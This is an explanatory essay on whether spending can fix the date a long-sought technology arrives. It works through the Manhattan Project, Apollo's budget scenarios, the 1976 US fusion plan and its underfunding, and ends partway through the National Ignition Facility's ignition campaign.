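# Whether funding sets the arrival date of a long-sought technology

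## The assumption that enough money buys a date

Governments and companies often set a budget and a target year for a technology that does not yet exist, and treat the budget as the means of meeting the date. Sponsors have done this for fusion power, a cure for cancer, the sequence of the human genome and an HIV vaccine. Investors and forecasters now do it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. The practice rests on the assumption that a technology everyone wants will arrive by a given year if somebody spends enough on it. A technology's arrival date is the year in which a working version first does what its sponsors set out to achieve. A dated goal is a public commitment to reach a stated result by a stated year. It is not obvious how far spending moves an arrival date, or when it can ensure that a dated goal is met.

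The assumption gets most of its credibility from two American programmes: the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon. Advocates of a big push on energy research have cited both as proof of what concentrated spending can do, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Each cost about 0.4% of US national income in its peak year, and each also started from a good deal of settled science.

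Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, according to the National Park Service's chronology. The US government first spent money on the subject in February 1940, when it provided $6,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). On 2 December 1942, a pile of graphite and uranium produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, as described in the online history *The Manhattan Project*. On 28 December, President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, had just advised him that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945 but unlikely sooner, according to the Atomic Archive's history of the project. The first test took place in July 1945, a couple of weeks after the period Bush had given. The project cost about $2.2 billion ($22 billion in 2008 dollars), roughly fifteen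 times an early estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944.

President Kennedy asked Congress on 25 May 1961 for a Moon landing "before this decade is out". Engineers at NASA's Langley centre could not at first believe he meant it, according to *Enchanted Rendezvous*, a history of how NASA chose its route to the Moon. The country had fifteen minutes of human spaceflight behind it. But Newton's mechanics had long since settled how to get to the Moon, large rockets already flew, and a bigger engine was in development. In February 1961 a NASA working group under George Low had concluded that the landing required "no invention or breakthrough", in a report that NASA's *Project Apollo*, a collection of the agency's papers, reproduces. Low's group did list serious unknowns, above all the effects of weightlessness and radiation on a crew. It could also point to flights, already planned, that would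 measure them. The landing came in July 1969. Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or roughly $309 billion in 2025 dollars, by the count in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

### Three claims about money and dates

"Money buys the date" can mean several things. It might mean that a given amount of funding fixes the year the technology arrives. A more cautious reading is only that more funding brings the date forward. It might also mean that the technology never arrives if funding stays below some level.

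People easily shift from one of these claims to another, though each needs quite different evidence. A single well-funded programme that misses its target year refutes the claim that funding fixes the date. Testing whether more funding brings a date forward would require seeing the same programme under two budgets. The claim that some minimum funding is necessary is the easiest to believe, but it supports the least. Going to the Moon takes money, but it doesn't follow that anybody who spends enough will get there by 1967.

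The people who ran Apollo distinguished target dates from forecasts better than many who later cited them. In October 1962 James Webb, NASA's administrator, answered a question from Kennedy about speeding up the landing. In his letter (NASA, 1962), he put the chance of meeting a target date set so far ahead at "no better than fifty-fifty", though he thought the odds of landing within the decade were excellent. He regarded a target date as a way to keep people working hard, not as a forecast, until much later in the development. Webb did believe that money could move the date, and he told Kennedy how much it would cost. But in May 1961 he and the Secretary of Defense had signed a memorandum, included in the papers collected by NASA, that warned against hoping to solve the space programme's problems "through the mere appropriation and expenditure of additional funds".

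### What a year cost in Apollo

A project's time-cost trade-off is the relation between how fast it finishes and how much it costs in total. Planners usually work it out task by task. Each task has a normal duration and a shorter "crash" duration that costs more, because it takes overtime, extra shifts, or parts ordered before the design is final. A sensible manager starts with the tasks that are cheapest to shorten, so each further month saved tends to cost more than the last.

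Apollo provides unusually clear estimates of what different arrival dates would cost. In November 1962 the director of the Bureau of the Budget sent Kennedy four funding scenarios, each pairing a budget path with an expected date for the Moon landing. US fusion planners used the same format in 1976. The figures below come from the Bureau of the Budget's *Memorandum for the President* and are in billions of dollars by fiscal year, with totals added.

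| Target for first landing | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1966 ("crash") | 3.6 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 16.9 |
| Mid-1967 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| Late 1967 (NASA's plan) | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| Late 1968 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 14.7 |

Moving the target from late 1967 to mid-1967 would have added nothing to the five-year cost, because an extra $400 million at once would have been offset by lower spending in 1965 and 1966. Moving it another six months earlier would have added $1.8 billion. (The 1968 scenario looks cheapest partly because the figures stop in 1967.) Webb explained the increase in his letter. A 1966 landing would have meant testing all the rocket's stages in parallel, developing duplicate components in case one failed, and running multiple shifts throughout. The schedule would have had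 no room for a significant test failure. Neither NASA nor the Bureau thought the crash option made an earlier success certain enough to be worth it. The Bureau also cautioned that these were planning targets, and that Kennedy should expect them to slip by as much as a year.

Kennedy added no money. The landing came later than all four target dates, and the reason is directly relevant to what the extra money could have done.

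### The critical path and parallel paths

Some steps in a project can overlap, and others can't start until earlier ones finish. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the project's shortest possible duration. If a building's foundations take six months and its walls four, while its windows take two months in a factory elsewhere, the building takes at least ten months. Paying the window-maker to work nights won't finish it sooner. Once a manager has shortened the longest chain enough, another chain becomes the longest, and further spending has to shorten that one.

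In Apollo, the longest chain of tasks ran through the Lunar Module, the craft that carried two astronauts down to the surface. No module fit to land existed until the summer of 1969. The historian Dwayne Day, in NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, judges that more funding at any time would not have changed this, because the designers had enough staff but faced basic technical problems. Webb's letter lends some support to that view. It lists four milestones that NASA would have to bring forward for a 1966 landing, all for the Saturn rockets and the command and service modules and none for the lander. NASA could have spent the $1.8 billion as proposed and still been waiting for a module that could land.

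Day also describes an acceleration that did work, which came from a change in testing rather than more money. Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA in 1962, believed the schedule would slip without another $400 million. His successor, George Mueller, agreed that it was slipping, and calculated in September 1963 that at the current pace the first landing might not come until 1971. Mueller decided to test all of a rocket's stages together in a single flight instead of one at a time. He cut the planned unpiloted Saturn V flights from six to three, and NASA eventually flew two.

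Day's verdict is counterfactual. The Planetary Society credits Apollo's success partly to having "the money it needed when it needed it", and observes that most later NASA programmes lacked early funding and missed their schedules. The two views are compatible because Apollo's budget was large enough that money was no longer the constraint. Less money would probably have delayed the landing, while more might have raised its cost without bringing it forward.

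Money does more where nobody knows which approach will work. A programme can then fund several approaches at once, so that one failure does not stop it. The Manhattan Project is the standard example. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which is extremely hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which a reactor could make. By 1941 physicists were considering at least four ways of separating uranium. The centrifuge received much of the early separation money. A British committee, whose report that summer spurred the Americans to act, dismissed every method except gaseous diffusion, which forces a gas through a very fine barrier. Within a year, according to the Department of Energy, both methods were in trouble. The centrifuge method looked likely to need tens of thousands of machines, and nobody could make the barrier for gaseous diffusion. In December 1942 Roosevelt approved plants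 for gaseous diffusion, an electromagnetic method and plutonium, but not for the centrifuge. A programme that had saved money by funding only the approach that looked best in 1941 might well have lost years.

### Why doubling the staff does not halve the wait

Adding people speeds up work less than proportionally, even when the work is on the critical path and everyone knows how to do it. The best-known version of this argument is Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, stated it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Newcomers have to learn the work from the people already doing it, which takes those people away from the work. Some tasks cannot be divided at all. Coordination also grows faster than headcount, since ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk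 to each other and twenty people form 190.

NASA's managers had made similar points in 1961, when Kennedy asked whether anyone was working 24 hours a day and, if not, why not. The agency replied that some projects were at an early stage of study or design, when people needed to exchange ideas and could not easily do so across shifts. Wernher von Braun, who led its rocket development, advised against a third shift for research and development. He wrote that two shifts with moderate overtime gave the best results in industry, and that long hours brought hazards from fatigue. He wanted more money, but he blamed the worst delays on rules, including a contracting procedure that took eight to ten months before anyone could start.

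Economists have a compact way to write this down. In the growth models that Charles Jones developed in the 1990s, the output of research in a year is proportional to research effort raised to a power λ (lambda) between zero and one:

output per year = a × S^λ

Annual progress can be modeled as aS^λ, where S is annual spending or the number of researchers, and a is a constant. When λ is below one, researchers duplicate each other's work or crowd onto the same problems, which economists call "stepping on toes". If a project needs a fixed amount of progress, its duration is proportional to 1/S^λ, and its total cost, which is annual spending times duration, is proportional to S^(1−λ). With λ = 0.5, doubling the annual budget of a ten-year project raises annual output by 41%, so the project takes about seven years and costs 41% more in total. To halve the time, the sponsor must spend four times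 as much a year and twice as much overall. With λ = 1, the sponsor could halve the time at no extra total cost, and with λ = 0, money would have no effect on the date.

Unlike Brooks's law, the formula implies that extra effort always helps at least a little. It also implies that a sponsor can buy any duration at some price, which cannot be right for a project whose steps have to follow one another.

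### An invented example

If one research team has a 2% chance of achieving a technology in any year, the average wait is 1/0.02, or 50 years. With ten teams working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%, and the average wait falls to about 5.5 years. This case is the most favorable to the popular assumption. Ten times the annual budget saves more than 44 years, while the total cost rises only from 50 team-years to about 55.

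Even here, funding does not fix a date. Ten teams have a 45% chance of success within three years and a 13% chance of no success after ten years. These figures also depend on the teams' chances being independent. If all the teams share an approach that has an even chance of being unworkable, adding more teams cannot raise the chance of success above 50%.

The next example adds a missing discovery, which is a fact, method or tool that the goal requires and nobody yet has. We assume that the discovery takes 25 years on average, however much anyone spends, and that the teams cannot begin until it is made.

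| Teams | Average wait, nothing missing | Average wait, discovery needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 75 years |
| 10 | 5.5 years | 30.5 years |
| 100 | 1.2 years | about 26 years |

The first tenfold increase still saves more than 44 years. The second saves about four, and further increases save almost no time. A goal with a deadline suffers more than the averages suggest. If the discovery has a 4% chance of turning up each year, which gives the 25-year average, it has about a 34% chance of turning up within ten years, and no budget can give a ten-year goal better odds than that.

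The weak point of the example is its assumption that spending has no effect on the discovery, which is usually what is disputed in real cases. The Manhattan Project's history offers evidence on both sides. Nobody had achieved a chain reaction in early 1940, and the first $6,000 supported the experiments that led to one, so money did help there. But Hahn and Strassmann were not working on a bomb when they discovered fission, and a bomb programme founded in 1935 with $2 billion would have had nothing to design. However, Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 without recognising that it had caused fission, and a larger field with more laboratories might have noticed sooner. Money can speed up discovery in general and still give a sponsor very little control over when a particular discovery comes.

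Planners can sometimes tell whether a project is still research or is ready to be scheduled. Low's group gave a completion date for each of the main chemical engines it needed. The nuclear rocket was also in active development, but the group declined to give a date for its crewed use because it considered the work still research.

### The budget nobody tried

Few historical comparisons are available to settle this. Kennedy could choose only one of his four scenarios, so nobody knows when the crash programme would have achieved a landing. Forecasts made at the time are a poor substitute. The *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (December 1960), from the President's Science Advisory Committee, forecast a landing no earlier than about 1975, after a further $26 to $38 billion of spending. Less than two months later, Low's group gave a forecast that was both earlier and cheaper, at 1968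 to 1971 for about $7 billion. The panel had scaled up the cost of the Saturn rocket by weight and assumed that its much larger successor would follow seven years later. The panel's date therefore came from an assumption about the order of the work, and the budget followed from that.

Artemis, NASA's current programme to return people to the Moon, is the closest thing to a second trial of this idea. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* puts Apollo's cost up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, and projects about $105 billion for Artemis from 2017 to a landing in 2028. Artemis would therefore use roughly a third of the money and take eleven years, compared with Apollo's eight. This fits the idea that more funding brings a date forward, but it is weak evidence, because the engineers of Artemis inherited the knowledge gained from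 Apollo and work under quite different politics.

A second difficulty is that money follows progress as well as causing it. Spending on the bomb rose from $6,000 in early 1940 to a $400,000 grant for a single method in December 1941, then to $500 million approved a year later. Each increase followed a result that made the goal look nearer. In March 1942, Ernest Lawrence's success in enriching small samples of uranium led Bush to tell Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible in 1944, and Roosevelt ordered the work pushed forward. A plot of budgets against results will therefore show the largest sums just before the success, partly because sponsors waited until success was in sight.

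Finally, the Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous because they worked, so anyone who judges research spending by them alone will miss the programmes that did less well. The Soviet Union also tried to land a cosmonaut on the Moon in the same decade as Apollo, and its Moon rocket failed on all four of its flights. In the United States, President Carter called the energy crisis of the 1970s the "moral equivalent of war", and between 1974 and 2008 the federal government spent about $118 billion in 2008 dollars on new energy technology. That is more than Apollo's $98 billion on the same basis, and more than five times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Yet the Congressional Research Service reports that most observers rate the energy programmes of the 1970s as less successful than either. It points to their conflicting goals and the need to sell the results to private buyers, whereas the bomb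 and the Moon landing each had one goal and one customer. The energy money was also spread over 35 years, which makes the comparison uneven.

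## The 1976 US plan for fusion power

Fusion research received part of the energy funding of the 1970s. In 1976 the officials in charge of it published five funding plans and, for four of them, the year in which a working reactor might result, roughly as Kennedy's budget director had done for the Moon landing. Congress soon provided less money than any of those four plans required, so nobody knows how accurate the dates were.

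Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, are the easiest pair to join, but even they repel each other too strongly to fuse unless they are heated to around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. The plasma also has to be dense enough for frequent collisions and hold its heat long enough for the reactions to release as much energy as was used to heat it. Physicists call the ratio of energy out to energy in Q, and breakeven is when Q equals one. No solid wall can contain such a plasma, so most fusion researchers have tried to hold it in place with magnetic fields.

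Until the late 1960s, plasmas kept escaping the magnetic fields meant to hold them, and the hotter they were, the faster they seemed to escape. Then in 1968 Soviet physicists reported far better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which external coils and a current through the plasma together supply the field. According to Brian Potter's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the Soviet machines had reached 10 million degrees and held their heat for up to 20 milliseconds, compared with one million degrees and one millisecond for Princeton's best machine. Western physicists suspected faulty measurements until a British team confirmed the temperature with a new laser thermometer in 1969. By 1972, 17 tokamaks were under construction outside the Soviet Union.

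Nobody fully understood why tokamaks did so well, so physicists relied on "scaling laws", rules of thumb fitted to experimental results. One of them suggested that doubling a tokamak's radius might make the plasma hold its heat four times as long. A rule like that makes progress look like something a government can buy, since engineers can estimate the price of a bigger machine. Robert Hirsch, who took over the US fusion programme in 1972, wanted to build bigger machines before the theory was complete. The programme's annual budget rose from just under $24 million in 1967 to $316 million in 1977.

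### Five budgets and four dates

Hirsch started the planning in December 1975, which led to the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (ERDA-76/110, 1976). The plan describes five "Logics", each a rule for spending. Each Logic aims for a demonstration reactor, a plant that makes net electricity and could be scaled up for commercial use. The plan gives costs in constant 1978 dollars, from fiscal year 1978 to the year the reactor starts.

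| Logic | Funding rule | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Support research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | – |
| II | Start new projects only when funds are available | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Start new projects when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Start new projects as soon as the need is clear, with money a secondary limit | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
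| V | Grant all reasonable requests immediately | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going from Logic II to Logic IV would have brought the reactor forward by twelve years and cut the total cost by 9%. Logic V would have brought it forward another three years but cost 36% more than Logic IV. Kennedy's advisers had described the same pattern on a smaller scale, in which saving the first few months cost nothing but the crash option was expensive.

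A faster programme could be cheaper because laboratories have to pay staff and run experiments every year, whether or not they are building a new machine. In the plan's cost breakdown, Logics II, III and IV all include the same four tokamaks, at a combined $2.63 billion. Operating costs, however, come to $10.1 billion over the 28 years of Logic II and only $8.3 billion over the 16 years of Logic IV. Logic V has slightly higher operating costs than Logic IV, at $8.5 billion. It also adds $5.1 billion of construction, more than half of it for alternatives to be pursued in parallel with the tokamak.

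The middle of the range was optimistic when judged by the formula for research effort introduced earlier, in which annual progress is proportional to S^λ. From Logic II to Logic IV, the average annual budget rises from about $580 million to $920 million, and the time to a reactor falls from 28 years to 16, which implies a λ of about 1.2. The economists' version of the formula doesn't allow a λ above one, which would mean that doubling the budget more than halves the wait. Between Logics IV and V, λ drops to about 0.4.

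Some of that optimism is reasonable, because a programme that finishes early saves on overheads. The rest comes from assuming that the same four machines will be enough at any speed, and that each will work well enough to justify the next. If one of them had revealed a problem that needed another machine, a faster programme would only have reached that problem sooner.

### Physics results as a condition

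The plan listed five variables that would set the pace of fusion development. Three were matters of policy (the need for fusion power, the nation's intent, and funding), and the other two were physics results and engineering results. The planners wrote that the plan was not "a roadmap to be followed blindly to the end goal".

The planners also scheduled reviews at which the programme could stop or change direction. Tokamaks would be reviewed in 1979, magnetic mirrors (which hold plasma in a straight tube with stronger fields at the ends) in 1982, and the remaining approaches in 1985. Reviewers would rate the physics and the engineering separately as "good", "fair" or "poor", and the ratings would determine which machine came next. For tokamaks under Logic III, they worked out how different results in 1979 would affect the date.

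| Case for tokamaks in 1979 | Next step | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Go straight to an experimental power reactor | 1995 |
| Reference | Build an ignition test reactor or a prototype first | 1998 |
| Pessimistic | Build another large hydrogen experiment before that | 2005 |
| Poor physics | Reassess in 1982 | No date |

So at a single level of funding, experimental results could move the date by ten years, almost as much as the twelve years between Logics II and IV. They could also remove the date altogether. If tokamaks failed, the planners hoped for a mirror reactor around 2004 or another type around 2007, and those dates depended on separate reviews.

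In the tokamaks of 1976, the ions, which have to fuse, were at about a tenth of the temperature a reactor would need. Experimenters heated them with beams of about 0.3 megawatts, while a reactor might need 100. The planners also noted that, according to theory, the way a plasma loses heat should change significantly at temperatures slightly above those already reached. The Princeton Large Torus, the machine meant to explore that range, had started up only seven months before. The schedule therefore relied on scaling laws from experiments below the temperature of the expected change, although a reactor would have to operate above it.

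The planners could not say whether a faster programme was riskier. Starting a machine before its predecessor has produced results adds risk, but a better-funded programme can reduce risk by running overlapping experiments. They also conceded that a plan could set an earlier date for the same money by requiring fewer demonstrated results before each new step. In general, two plans with the same budget and target date may therefore differ a great deal in how much has to go right.

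### What Congress provided

The administration almost immediately chose a slower pace than Logic III. Officials told Congress in 1976 that a demonstration reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy called the delay "unacceptable" and added money. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000), a history for the Congressional Research Service, lists the appropriations for each year. The table compares them with two of the 1976 budgets, in millions of 1978 dollars, using Rowberg's adjustment for inflation.

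| Fiscal year | Appropriated | Logic II (2005) | Logic III (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 325 | 303 | 410 |
| 1979 | 322 | 291 | 430 |
| 1980 | 297 | 329 | 521 |
| 1981 | 298 | 386 | 648 |
| 1982 | 322 | 403 | 755 |
| 1983 | 314 | 389 | 715 |
| 1984 | 303 | 413 | 648 |
| 1985 | 273 | 415 | 686 |
| 1986 | 231 | 506 | 794 |
| 1987 | 203 | 573 | 835 |
| 1988 | 190 | 572 | 879 |
| 1989 | 192 | 567 | 875 |
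| 1990 | 173 | 613 | 746 |

(The 1980 figure for Logic III is the sum of the separate cost lines, which do not add up to the printed total.)

Congress gave slightly more than Logic II required in 1978 and 1979. By the end of 1983 the programme had received 89% of the money Logic II required, so funding up to then was close to the path towards a reactor in 2005. Over the next seven years funding fell further behind, because Logic II required more money for larger machines just as Congress was cutting the budget. By 1990 the programme had received $3.4 billion since 1978, compared with $5.8 billion under Logic II and $8.9 billion under Logic III.

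Inflation hid much of this at the time. In current dollars the budget grew until 1984, when it reached $471 million, but in real terms it peaked in 1977. The table may even understate the decline. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) used price indices specific to research, which rose faster than Rowberg's. The 1986 budget was worth about $180 million in 1978 dollars, rather than $231 million, by the indices in *Data for Figures*, an appendix to OTA's 1987 fusion study.

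Congress did set a target date in law. In 1979 a House committee had asked the Department of Energy to price a demonstration reactor for 1995 and another for 2000. The estimates were $12.1 billion and $11.9 billion in 1981 dollars, so the earlier reactor would have cost only 2% more in total. But it would have needed more than $1 billion a year at times, while spending on the later one would have peaked at $700 million a year. Rowberg thinks these high annual sums were the main reason the department and its predecessor did not take the faster option. This seems plausible, since appropriations committees vote on one year's spending and get no credit for saving their successors overheads.

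The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 then set targets of 1990 for a fusion engineering device and 2000 for a demonstration reactor. The Act authorised the money, but Congress had to provide it through separate appropriations, and these were never large enough. The new Reagan administration was not hostile to fusion at first. Its first budget requested $460 million for fusion, up from $396 million the year before, while cutting the request for renewable energy by almost two thirds. The main cuts came in the middle of the decade. Oil prices fell by almost 70% in real terms between 1981 and 1986, and fusion came to seem less urgent.

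Congress's support for fusion depended on how far off it seemed, as well as on oil. In 1984 a House committee was concerned by Department of Energy statements that practical fusion power was still 40 to 50 years away. Rowberg sees the realisation that fusion would take decades more as a turning point in how Congress treated the programme. This makes it hard to infer cause and effect from the table, since low budgets delayed the reactor, but Congress also cut budgets because the reactor looked further off than it had in 1976.

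### One machine and its missing successors

Under Logic III, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would start in mid-1981 and burn deuterium and tritium. An ignition test reactor or a prototype power reactor would follow in 1985. Ignition is the point at which fusion reactions keep the plasma hot without outside heating. An experimental power reactor would make net electricity by 1991, and the demonstration reactor would start in 1998.

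Princeton built TFTR to reach breakeven, and the machine produced its first plasma in 1982. It didn't use tritium at high power until the 1990s. In 1994 it briefly produced a record 10 megawatts of fusion power, but heating the plasma took about three times that much power (a Q of 0.3).

None of the machines meant to follow TFTR was built. Congress paid for early design work on the first, the Compact Ignition Tokamak, but refused construction money in 1988 because of budget constraints and agreed to the project's cancellation in 1990. A cheaper replacement, the Burning Plasma Experiment, lasted until 1991. An even smaller machine, the Tokamak Physics Experiment, ended when Congress cut the fusion budget by about $100 million for 1996. The same cut led TFTR to close. The main backup to the tokamak, the mirror machine, had already been dropped. Livermore laboratory finished a large one in the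 1980s, mothballed it the next day, and never ran an experiment on it.

According to OTA, spending on fusion construction fell almost 90%, from $114 million in 1982 to less than $13 million in 1986, while the operating budget rose a little. The United States kept most of its fusion scientists but stopped giving them new machines. In terms of the 1976 plan, it kept paying the overheads of Logic II without the construction that was supposed to end them.

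Fusion researchers tried twice in 1990 to restart the schedule. In March the directors of the main US fusion laboratories, including John Sheffield of Oak Ridge, published *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (1990). They restated the 1976 estimate as $36 billion in 1990 dollars, counted from the beginning of US fusion research. They thought $29 billion would now be enough, partly because other countries would share the work. The government had already spent about $11 billion, which left $18 billion. They asked for $600 million a year, which would cover the remainder in thirty years, and gave a nominal date of 2020.

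After fourteen more years of experiments, the laboratory directors did not think the total cost had grown, which is the best evidence that money had moved the date. The dates in the two plans differ by 22 years largely because the directors assumed the money would come more slowly. Their $600 million was worth about $315 million in 1978 dollars, little more than half the average annual budget of Logic II. However, the directors were also asking for the money, and their total was a forecast, like the one from 1976.

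In September an official committee under Guyford Stever, a former foreign secretary of the National Academy of Engineering, gave the Secretary of Energy a similar answer. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee's *Final Report* (1990) proposed a demonstration reactor by 2025 and a commercial plant by 2040. The committee said annual spending on all fusion research, including military work on laser fusion, would have to rise to about $1 billion. It warned that less money would cause delays and increase the technical risk. It also wanted the government to authorise the Burning Plasma Experiment in the 1992 budget, but the project was cancelled before that fiscal year ended. Magnetic fusion received $275 million in 1991 and $244 million in 1996. The Department of Energy kept 2025 as its target until 1995 and then stopped setting a target date. No demonstration reactor existed anywhere at the end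 of 2025.

### The argument over the "fusion never" chart

A popular chart plots the budgets of the 1976 plan as tall humps, each marked with the date of its reactor, except Logic I, which is a flat line along the bottom labeled "fusion never". Actual US spending falls below even that line. The label is a fair summary of the plan, which said that at the pace of Logic I "a practical fusion power system might never be built".

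Many fusion scientists take the chart as proof that fusion is late because nobody paid for it. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that for much of its history the field had funding only at a "sub-critical level". He thinks the programme stagnated for twenty years because nobody invested enough to solve all the problems, not because the physics was impossible.

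US fusion budgets never matched Logic II for more than a few years and never came near Logic III. The planners' promise of a reactor by 1998 depended on funding that Congress did not provide, so it is unfair to say they failed to deliver. In 1990, the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee also found that the big tokamaks had met the goals their designers set in the early 1970s, at least if one used results from deuterium experiments to project how the machines would have performed with tritium. The committee thought that scientists knew enough to build a machine with a Q of at least 5 by 2000.

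Even while budgets were still high, Congress's auditors doubted that the money would produce a reactor on time. In *Fusion* (1979), the General Accounting Office found that parts of the programme were still basic research, so it was "premature to assume" that scientists had identified all the problems. It reported that they did not yet know how to keep impurities out of the plasma or refuel a working reactor, and that with the materials of the time, radiation would wear out a reactor's inner wall within ten years. Department officials themselves expected significant amounts of commercial fusion energy only between 2025 and 2050.

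The auditors also had earlier forecasts to consider. In 1970 officials told Congress that they would prove the scientific feasibility of magnetic fusion by 1980. In 1973 they said the programme was slightly ahead of schedule and would reach breakeven in the late 1970s. By 1979 the expected date was the mid-1980s. Spending on magnetic and laser fusion from 1974 to 1979 was nearly one and a half times the total for the previous 23 years. The forecasts slipped during this period of higher spending, so a lack of funds does not explain that part of the delay very well.

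TFTR is a more direct test because Congress did pay for it. It started about a year late, a respectable delay for a machine of its kind. But it didn't reach breakeven in the 1980s, and its later tritium experiments fell short of breakeven by a factor of three. The advisory committee had projected 10 to 30 megawatts of fusion power from those experiments, and they produced 10 in 1994. TFTR therefore missed its main goal even though it was funded. The plan allowed for such results, but they fit its pessimistic dates rather than 1998.

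Potter's explanation, in IFP's history, is that fusion researchers had to develop a technology and explore an unfamiliar state of matter at the same time, and that progress on either often had to wait for the other. He repeats a comparison with an Apollo programme that had to work out Newton's laws while building its rockets. Some of the most important advances of the 1980s were surprises. In 1982 West German researchers found by chance the conditions, now known as H-mode, in which a plasma held its heat and density much better. Four years later the TFTR team accidentally doubled how long its plasma held heat, after an unusually thorough cleaning of the vessel. Japan's big tokamak could not reach H-mode until engineers rebuilt it, and nobody was sure why.

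No planner in 1976 could have scheduled these discoveries, but they count partly for the case for funding as well as against it. Researchers made them on machines that governments had built with 1970s money, and more machines would have given them more chances of unexpected results. The discoveries also helped the programme, which is a reason to think that a richer programme might have made more helpful discoveries as well as run into more problems.

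Hirsch, who had started the 1976 plan, gave the harshest verdict on tokamaks. In 1985 he said that the tokamak was probably an impractical design for a power plant, and that years of research had not dealt with the "fatal flaws" of its complex geometry. Experts in the electricity industry had told the auditors much the same in 1979. If Hirsch was right, Logic III might have produced a working reactor that no utility wanted, and so missed the plan's goal. But his view never became the consensus, and the international project ITER and some of the best-funded private companies have kept to the tokamak. The 1976 plan also included money for alternatives, but these were among the first things cut when budgets fell.

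The chart is also harder to interpret because it shows only American spending. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration estimated that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's effort. In 1982 the United States, Japan and the European Community together spent about $1.04 billion on fusion, according to OTA. That is roughly $730 million in 1978 dollars, almost exactly the Logic III budget for that year, which the planners had thought would let the United States reach the goal alone. In 1986 the three still spent a combined total of about four fifths of the Logic III figure.

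By this measure the rich countries did pay for something like Logic III, at least for a few years. But each of the three built its own large tokamak of the same generation, and none built the next one, which Logic III would have paid for. Three similar machines gave better evidence about the scaling laws than one would have, but only a larger machine could show how a plasma behaves when fusion supplies most of its heat. By 2024 no magnetic device had reached that condition. The way governments divided the money may have mattered as much as the total.

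Rowberg writes that if the money had been available, scientists might have proved the feasibility of fusion on the 1976 timetable, and "possibly" had a demonstration plant running too. He seems right to be less sure about the plant. Researchers had a design for an ignition experiment by the late 1980s, but Congress would not pay to build it. With Logic III funding, they would very probably have had such a machine by the 1990s. The demonstration reactor depended on what the ignition experiment found, and on walls, magnets and fuel systems that nobody had yet tested together. There are no results against which to check that part of the forecast. The United States has really tried only the first of the five Logics. Its forecast has held so far, but it would also have held if the physics had made fusion power unworkable at any level of funding.

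## Fusion projects that did get their money

Since the 1990s a few large fusion projects have had the kind of money that the planners of 1976 never got, though none has tested the 1976 dates directly. The one that has come furthest is the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a stadium-sized laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The US nuclear weapons programme paid for it because tiny fusion explosions in a laboratory could help scientists judge ageing warheads without testing them. Construction ran from 1997 to 2009. The laser was finished seven years late and had cost $3.5 billion, more than $2 billion over budget, according to Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* (2011).

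NIF compresses its fuel with lasers instead of holding it with magnets. Its 192 beams enter a small gold cylinder, whose walls turn the light into X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a peppercorn-sized capsule of deuterium and tritium, and the recoil crushes the rest inwards. If the capsule collapses fast enough and stays round, the fuel fuses within about ten trillionths of a second. Ignition at NIF means the target releases at least as much energy as the laser delivers.

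In 2005 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set up a $1.6 billion campaign to reach ignition by the end of fiscal year 2011. *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put the cost at more than $2 billion and the new deadline at the end of September 2012, and blamed weak management. NNSA had also expanded the campaign's goal from achieving ignition once to achieving it reliably.

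The auditors repeated a warning from JASON, a group of outside scientists who advise the government, which had judged in 2005 and again in 2009 that ignition in 2010 was possible but unlikely. Livermore was more confident. Its scientists calculated that 1.2 to 1.3 megajoules would be enough, so it planned to use that much in its first attempt, although NIF was designed for 1.8.

### A working laser and a wrong model

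The laser performed as its builders had promised, firing at 2 megajoules by the summer of 2012. About 80% of its time over two years had gone to work on ignition. But when the campaign ended on 30 September, the experiments were still about a factor of ten short of ignition, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012).

Progress had stalled well before that. The physicists tracked it with a single number, calculated from the energy released and the density of the compressed fuel. A value of 1 corresponded to a yield of one megajoule. The best value rose fivefold between June and November 2011, to 0.1. It was still 0.1 the following July, according to *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012), a summary of outside experts' views for the Department of Energy.

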